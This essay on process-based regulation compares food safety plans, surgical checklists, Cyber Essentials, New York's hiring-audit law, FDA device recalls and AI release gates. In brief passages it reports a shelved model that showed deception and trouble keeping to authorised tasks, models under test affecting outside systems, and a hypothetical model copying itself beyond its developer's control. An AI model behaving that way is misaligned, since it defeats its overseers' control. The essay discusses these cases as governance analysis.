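Governments sometimes require companies to plan how they will manage a risk, without specifying the method or the result. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that this makes most sense when companies differ and results are hard to measure. If companies are alike and their technology changes slowly, a regulator can require a particular device instead. If the regulator can easily measure the result, it can set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it.

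Meat processing is one example. Inspectors can't see or smell most bacteria, and some meat has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive. Plants also differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. US regulators therefore adopted a system called HACCP. Each company identifies the points in its process where contamination could occur, sets a limit for each point, monitors it and records what it did when something went wrong.

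Whether a company will follow its own plan depends on what it stands to gain. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs C, and carrying out the plan brings the company a net gain of M. The company learns M only after planning. Before that, it can only estimate the expected gain, E(M).

| Before planning | After planning | What the law has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| E(M) is more than C | M is positive | Nothing |
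| E(M) is less than C | M is positive | Planning |
| E(M) is more than C | M is negative | Carrying out the plan |
| E(M) is less than C | M is negative | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. They also show how enforcement can backfire. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then make the company carry out at a cost of $2 million. The expected gain becomes

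0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the company would rather not look. An AI developer that must repair every weakness its testers find has a similar reason to go easy on the testing. The regulator therefore has to check how hard the company looked, as well as what it did about the results.

Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but not to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of plants reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because using less of a chemical often saves money.

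The best evidence that planning laws work comes from 14 US states that adopted them for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those covered by such laws made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released than those that were not. This comparison is less prone to selection bias than the certification studies because the laws applied to keen and reluctant managers alike, though states with these laws may have differed from the others in other ways.

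Another weakness is that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Bennear also found that the covered plants were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a material or redesigning a step. These changes are the equivalent of technical fixes in AI. The planning laws seem to have worked largely by making managers look for improvements that engineers already knew how to make. A similar planning requirement might well lead an AI company to discover that its agent doesn't need permission to delete files, but it would not show the company how to make the model immune to prompt injection.

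### When inspectors can only check the paperwork

The food-safety rules required companies to carry out their plans, but regulators struggled to check whether they did. The US Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line. During about half of these visits, the line wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the records. Three years after the rules began, most fish processors' plans still didn't comply.

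The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but according to a government audit that Coglianese and Lazer cite, they could check only whether staff followed the plant's plan. They lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing every plan could take up to five more years.

Coglianese and Lazer also expected some companies to omit hazards from their plans if they were expensive to fix and an inspector was unlikely to notice them. Regulators turned to planning because companies know about hazards that outsiders miss, so these omissions would defeat its purpose.

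Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, cite research linking HACCP food-safety rules to a fall in foodborne illness. But they warn that companies can "go through the motions" if nobody audits them, so they want AI regulation to include audits.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist is almost purely a process control, and two large studies of it reached very different results. The surgical team stops before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and someone reads out questions such as whether the patient has had antibiotics and whether all the sponges are accounted for.

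Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied 101 Ontario hospitals that adopted checklists around the time the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly on checklist use.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
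| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The margin of error for deaths ran from a reduction of about 20% to an increase of about 3%, so Ontario's hospitals could have had a modest benefit, but one far smaller than the near-halving in the earlier study.

Both studies compared hospitals with their own past and had no control group, so other changes during the period could have affected either result. Staff in the eight hospitals knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful in ways unrelated to the checklist. Ontario's hospitals started with far lower death rates than the eight did, and many may already have been doing what the checklist asks. In the 2009 study, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56%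 to 83%. A hospital that already gave nearly every patient antibiotics on time would have had less room to improve.

How the hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local teams trained their colleagues. In Ontario, hospitals reported using the checklist in more than nine out of ten operations, but a report of use can mean little more than a tick on a form. In 2012, Levy and colleagues described an American children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist meant to be completed before the first cut. Observers watched 142 operations there, and no team completed every item.

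A randomised trial supports the view that the checklist works when staff really use it. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using the departments still waiting as the comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. A health system can lose much of this benefit when it requires every hospital to adopt the form at once, as happened in Ontario.

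Even where it succeeded, the checklist reminded people to use antibiotics and oxygen monitors, which already worked, and didn't replace anything technical. A similar checklist for AI could usefully include an item on whether someone has removed an agent's access to the payroll system, because removing it is effective. An item on whether the model resists prompt injection would be much less useful, because a team that answered "no" would have no reliable way to fix it.

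### Cyber Essentials and the missing comparison group

Computer security is closer to the AI problem because attackers adapt. Since 2014 the British government has backed a certificate called Cyber Essentials, which covers firewalls, secure settings, security updates, user account controls, and malware protection. The basic certificate relies on a questionnaire that an assessor checks, while the "Plus" version adds hands-on testing.

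The government has publicised insurance data in which organisations with these controls made 92% fewer claims. The scheme may not account for all of that difference, because organisations that seek a security certificate probably take security more seriously to begin with. The figure also usually appears without the number of policies behind it or any adjustment for size and sector.

Suppose uncertified organisations make ten claims a year per 1,000 policies and certified ones make 0.8, which matches the reported difference of 92%. If the certified organisations would have made four claims without the scheme, because they are smaller or better run, the scheme reduced their claims by 80%. If they would have made one, it reduced them by 20%, and the published figure is consistent with both cases. Selection could explain the whole difference only if certified organisations were already more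 than 12 times safer, which seems unlikely, so it is plausible that the scheme had some effect.

Insurance may also distort the comparison. Small British organisations that certify can get a basic cyber insurance policy free. If the data include these policies, some holders may not have claimed because they had forgotten they were insured, or because the policy covered less.

Laboratory work is better evidence that the measures help. Researchers at Lancaster University took 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and assessed what would happen if they were exploited in typical small-business networks. The five controls fully or partly blocked nearly all of them. The test didn't cover skilled attackers who write new tools for a specific target.

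Cyber Essentials, which supporters of AI governance sometimes cite as a success for certification, mostly certifies technical measures. For example, an assessor asks whether the organisation has installed important updates within 14 days, and the protection comes from the updates themselves. The scheme is therefore good evidence for combining technical measures with a process that checks they are in place. It provides very little evidence about whether certifying management procedures alone would work.

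### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has some of the most thorough certification of any industry, yet regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a fatal design fault. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots corrected it.

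The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff didn't know. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, according to a congressional investigation published in 2020.

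A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA first responded with a process control, ordering airlines to tell pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that the MCAS flight-control software was using. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing changed the software. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

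Most companies using AI would envy a routine that works 99% of the time, but that was not nearly reliable enough for this fault. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor as instructed, but at that speed they couldn't bring the nose back up by hand.

Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event, and never push harder than the pilots could pull. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The grounding prevented further crashes for 20 months without fixing the plane, much as the freeway ban did for Waymo, but airlines could carry passengers in it again only after the redesign.

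Certification is still useful. Airliners are very safe, and regulators discovered the fault partly because aviation has independent crash investigators and recorders that survive impact. But the system was much better at learning from the crashes than at preventing the first one, and the FAA grounded the plane only after the second.

### What carries over to AI

Coglianese and Crum think planning rules suit AI unusually well because AI products vary so much and change so quickly that a regulator can't write detailed technical rules for all of them. They compare good regulation to a dog's leash, which allows movement but needs someone holding the other end. They accept fixed performance tests for narrow products. For example, they say it would be reasonable to expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the ordinary test for brakes.

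In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to identify her, and the person supervising it was distracted. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of Uber's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, but the extra tests would have saved her only if Uber had responded by improving the software, keeping the car off the road at night or supervising it better.

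Planning rules are most attractive where results are hard to measure, but that is also where a regulator will find it hardest to learn whether the plans are working. Robustness to adaptive attacks is hard to measure because test results depend so much on the attacker. An AI regulator could easily end up like the meat inspectors, able to check whether staff followed a plan but not whether the plan was good.

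Older industries also know much more about how their products fail. A HACCP plan starts from a list of hazards, and food scientists know most of the bacteria that make people ill. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises AI rules for assuming that the harms of AI can be listed in the same way and tied to a stable product. This objection is fair for a general-purpose agent, whose users keep finding new things to do with it, but it may be too pessimistic for a narrow system such as a tuberculosis detector.

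The long accident records of older industries matter because measuring a modest improvement requires data on many accidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, a researcher needs about 350 incidents in the comparison group and 280 in the group with the process control, if both groups are the same size. Factory injuries are common enough to reach those numbers. If 100 companies with an AI control and 100 without it each had about one serious incident a year, the study would take three and a half years. By then most of the companies would have replaced the model they started with, so the result might not apply to their current one.

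A defender of process controls can fairly reply that aviation and medicine began without any of these advantages. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, decades before anyone had shown that germs cause disease. Its death rate fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. A routine and a count of deaths were enough to achieve this, even though Semmelweis's theory was wrong or incomplete.

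Early jet travel is a more mixed precedent. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, the authorities grounded the Comet. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and varied the pressure until the metal split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened it. Nobody had understood this failure well enough beforehand, so the industry did learn from its accidents, as the reply suggests. But what it learned was how to build stronger aircraft, and the Comet returned to passenger service only after a redesign.

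The reply is strongest for accidents and distribution shift. A company that counts its failures and changes its routines can make progress before anyone understands the model, as Semmelweis did with hand-washing in Vienna before anyone understood infection. The reply is much weaker for attacks, because attackers, unlike bacteria, study the rules and look for ways around them. Routines that people repeat hundreds of times a day are a tempting target. In 2015, American news organisations reported that government testers had smuggled mock weapons or explosives through airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners had procedures, training and years of practice.

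## What has happened where AI governance was relied on?

The airport screeners' failures were discovered because somebody measured what got past them. Checking whether they had followed the procedure would not have revealed those failures. Few AI rules have been in force long enough for a similar test, but New York City's law on hiring tools, the US system for clearing medical devices and the release policies of AI companies have all left some record. The questions for each are whether people followed the process, whether the process found the problem, and whether somebody still had to change the technology.

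### New York's audit law for hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Bias differs from poor robustness, but the two overlap when a tool works worse on people unlike those in its training data. The law is a useful test case because it relies almost entirely on process.

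The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for a group divided by its rate for the most selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

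In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) counted 18 employers out of 391 that had published an audit report, 13 that had published a notice, and only 11 that had published both.

### Why a missing notice does not prove a breach

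The count can't show whether 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgement.

Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs. One gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, so the law applies. The other reverses the weights and is exempt, so its applicants get no audit even though the same model scored them. Nobody outside the companies can see the weights.

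Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why an investigator might find nothing. Some would be breaches and others would not.

| What the employer may have done | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| Used no automated tool | No |
| Used a tool without having heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| Decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it was wrong |
| Used a tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
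| Paid for an audit and withheld the results | Yes, if it used the tool |
| Sent notices by email or post | No, because the law allows this |
| Published the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be easy to find |

They call this "null compliance," meaning that investigators have no evidence that an employer complied and no way to tell whether it had to. Investigators therefore don't know how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 published reports would mean 90% compliance if it covered 20 of them, but only 6% if it covered 300.

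Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law therefore seems to have changed at least one employer's behaviour, though applicants gained only if the people who replaced the tool were fairer.

### What the published audits can hide

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

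That seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but much of the difference may come from how each team counted. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one below 0.8 (1 − 0.977^30).

Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45% of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group and 50% of the most selected group, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race, and they all belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them, that group's selection rate would be 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Under this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated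 that 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

The law also lets an employer use data that the auditor has pooled from several employers and jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60% of both white and Black applicants for one job, but 60% of white and 42% of Black applicants for another. The ratio of Black to white selection rates for the second job is 0.7. If both jobs get the same number of applicants from each group, the pooled ratio is 51/60, or 0.85, and the audit doesn't show the lower ratio for the second job.

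A pooled audit can miss adverse impact in individual jobs, as real hiring data show. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. Across all applications, the ratio for Black applicants was about 0.90. But when the researchers examined each job separately, 10.6% of the jobs they could assess had an adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction for testing so many jobs at once. Those jobs received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. The data end in 2022, before the law took effect, so they don't show how employers responded to it.

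The vendor also aimed to remove bias from each model during development. A model that treats two groups alike in testing may treat them differently when the applicants differ from those in the test data, which is a form of distribution shift. Auditing the model separately for each job could have found this, but the vendor would still have had to change the model, or the employer would have had to stop using it for that job.

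An audit of one employer also cannot reveal how failures accumulate across many. Of the people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for rejection every time, more than the researchers would expect by chance. Some employers shared a model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the others.

### When the state checked the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When the state auditors rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring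 tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They also explain that all 32 companies the city reviewed came from lists of employers that had published a bias audit. The review therefore couldn't have found an employer that should have published an audit but hadn't.

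The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had received few complaints, but rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved. If 100 employers each wronged one applicant, five of those applicants realised it and phoned to complain, and a quarter of the calls got through, the city would receive about one complaint.

In June 2025 the department's then commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Federal buyers of AI have had similar trouble finding experts. After the audit, the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It declined to look for violations no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors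 had found.

Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research division, and is paying particular attention to AI. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits, and more accurate ones, but the law still wouldn't require anyone to repair a tool with a low ratio. Since January 2026, Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*), so they can't comply just by measuring the problem.

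### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies may sell them, so its process is much closer to a gate than New York's. Most AI devices go through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that 510(k) doesn't require a prospective study, in which researchers decide what to measure and then follow new patients. The older product may never have had a prospective study either, so the new device can be cleared with the same gap in evidence.

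A manufacturer can follow the clearance process correctly and still sell a device that nobody has tested in ordinary clinical use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

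*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. Manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for 505 of the 903 devices, but for only 13 of the 43 that were recalled.

| | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
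| No such study reported | 398 | 30 | 7.5% |

Devices without a reported study were nearly three times as likely to be recalled. A more recent cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with recall.

Clinical studies may prevent recalls by exposing faults before a device goes on sale. But careful companies may run more studies and also build better devices, much as firms that sought safety certificates already had fewer injuries. Older devices have also had longer to develop problems, and their manufacturers may have disclosed less. If these explanations account for most of the difference in recalls, requiring every manufacturer to run a study would prevent fewer recalls than the table suggests.

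A study also has to include the right patients. Of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study, only two had published results by age and one by sex. A hospital with mostly elderly patients could learn little from a study without results by age about how well the device would work there.

A recall doesn't necessarily take a device out of use, because the remedy can be a software update, as it was in Waymo's recalls. The newer cohort study found that companies had formally withdrawn few AI devices from the market. When the fault is a diagnostic error, someone normally has to correct the software or stop doctors from using it on the patients it misdiagnoses. So the FDA's process can identify a device that needs repair, but often only after doctors have started using it.

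### A shelved model and a dropped promise

AI companies have their own release gates, which are tests or reviews that a model must pass before public release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. In September, Reuters reported OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

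By following its process, OpenAI found the problem before any customer had the model. That is a better result than New York's audits or many device clearances achieved. But OpenAI gave up a planned release and said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing other releases.

After shelving the first model, OpenAI released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. These events alone do not show what changed in between. OpenAI might have retrained the first model, built the second from a different starting point, or put more safeguards around it. An outsider would need a description of the changes and both models' results on the same tests to credit the gate with a technical improvement.

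The explanation matters because a company can pass a gate by trying repeatedly. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time. A company that submits ten unsafe versions has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95^10). The chance is higher if engineers also adjust each version until it does well on that particular test. A pass after several failures is more convincing when the engineers can say what was wrong and how they fixed it. Testing also carries risks. In 2026, some models under test affected systems outside the test.

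A company can also change a safety condition it has set for itself. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Anthropic said it would instead publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

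Critics think this removed the protection when it was most needed. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center cited the February decision and also accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it.

Anthropic reasonably argues that the public may be no safer if one company pauses and its customers move to a less careful rival. But the same argument applies to every company in the race, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Outsiders therefore can't treat a voluntary promise to pause as equivalent to a technical fix such as a permission limit, which continues to work when a competitor releases a better model. The promise lasts only as long as the company is willing to lose business to rivals.

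### Planning for failed prevention

Even a strict release gate will sometimes let a dangerous model through. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that leading AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what to do when prevention fails. They set out what triggers stricter safeguards and who decides. But each policy mainly covers one company's own decisions, while responding to a serious failure would involve many organisations.

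Suppose a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control but doesn't improve itself. It is unclear how dangerous this is. The developer knows the model best, a cloud company may be running the copy without realising it, and a government may have the authority to order a shutdown. If they have never discussed such a case, the copy will still be running while they agree on what is happening and who should act.

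Mengesha attributes the lack of preparation to incentives. A company that keeps staff on standby or limits a product bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Anthropic gave much the same reason for abandoning a unilateral pause. Mengesha adds that companies value vagueness, because a published trigger would commit them to act when they might prefer not to. Mengesha also criticises a provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. The provision is open about its conditions, but it relaxes a commitment and does nothing to limit the damage.

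Other dangerous fields have already prepared for failures. World Health Organization members must report certain disease outbreaks within a set time. Nuclear operators share a standard vocabulary for describing incidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during an emergency.

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" for AI, which would work roughly as follows:

1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as the escaped copy.
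2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to switch off the copy.
4. Drills and real incidents show which plans need to change.

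A company could write an impressive plan and ignore it. Mengesha therefore suggests that companies post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger in their own plan occurred. Good plans could also make a company eligible for government contracts. These incentives would work only if the authority could tell that a trigger had occurred, and the company might be the only one with that information.

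The registry is a proposal, and nobody has shown that it would reduce harm. It is meant to lower the average damage per failure in the expected-harm formula, not the failure rate. It could greatly reduce the damage from a cyberattack that spreads over several days, but it would help much less once someone had published a stolen model, because no response can retrieve every copy. Mengesha does not present planning as a replacement for prevention, and thinks prevention should still come first for the most extreme risks.

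### Symbolic compliance

The bigger worry is that governance can make systems worse by giving organisations a cheaper alternative to fixing them. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil-rights laws. Many practised what researchers call symbolic compliance, creating policies, offices and complaint procedures that showed their commitment to equality but did not necessarily change how managers treated people. Courts came to accept these structures as evidence of fairness.

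Gerchick and colleagues found that some of New York's bias audits used invented applicants to whom the auditor had assigned random scores. Random scores tend to produce similar results for every group, whatever the real tool does. Another audit used only test data and showed every result in green on a dashboard. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published case of that auditor failing a tool.

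A certificate could weaken a vendor's incentive to repair a tool. Suppose a vendor expects bias in its software to cost it $500,000 in lost sales and legal claims, and a repair costs $400,000. The vendor would make the repair. But if a $50,000 audit certificate would reassure customers and courts enough to reduce the expected loss to $200,000, the certificate and the remaining losses would cost only $250,000. The vendor would then buy the certificate and skip the repair, leaving applicants worse off than if no certificate existed.

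Disclosure can also discourage companies from finding out about a problem. Wright and colleagues note that an employer could be fined at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for breaking Local Law 144, and that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a bad audit might therefore risk the fine rather than publish evidence that plaintiffs could use. Auditors interviewed for a related study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning laws also predicts that companies will be reluctant to look for problems.

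Defenders of governance can reply that these are faults in the design of particular rules. In the example, a regulator could ban the vendor from selling its software until the impact ratio reached 0.8 for every job. If sales would bring in $1 million in profit, the vendor would have a strong reason to spend $400,000 on the repair. A milder rule could require the certificate to show the ratio for each job. Customers could then see the problem and would be less likely to be reassured by the certificate.

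OpenAI's decision is some evidence for this reply. A company earns nothing from a model it shelves, so a gate that actually stops releases gives engineers and managers a shared reason to fix the problems found there. Wright and colleagues also see some value in New York's law, because it makes employers measure their tools, discuss them and consider whether they need them. That argument is more persuasive for employers that took part than for the many that decided the law didn't apply to them.

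Several changes would make symbolic compliance harder. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to a public collection and keep old audits available, because some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

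Connecticut will try a weaker combination. From October 2027, its employers will have to tell applicants about automated tools but won't have to audit them. Courts will be able to consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues, according to Cunningham and Witt. Employers will have a reason to test well and act on the results if judges examine the tests closely, but if judges accept any test as a sign of good faith, Connecticut could repeat the pattern that Edelman described.

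### The outcomes nobody has counted

Local Law 144 is meant to reduce discrimination, but Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether it has. To find out, researchers would need to know which employers use automated tools and what share of each group they hired before and after the law. They would also need the same figures for employers without such tools, because the people who replace a biased tool may be more biased. Published audits contain little of this information. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, and most audits didn't identify the job, so even a simple comparison over time is difficult.

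*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers have tested about one cleared device in 450 for its effect on patients, so information about what happens to patients is mostly missing. Recall figures are a poor substitute because a recall requires somebody to notice the fault. A device with no recalls may be reliable, or its hospitals may not be checking. Recall figures also count a faulty device once, whether it was used on a hundred patients or a million. Regulators would learn more from the number of errors per 10,000 uses, recorded separately for each software version and patient group.

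Outsiders mostly learn about an AI company's release gate when it stops a well-known model. To judge the gate, they would need to know how many models the company tested, how many it held back, what it changed, and how often the released models later did what the tests were meant to prevent. Only that record after release can show how to interpret the number held back. A company that stops one model in ten could have a strict gate or poor engineers, and a company that stops none could have excellent engineers or a gate too lax to stop any model.
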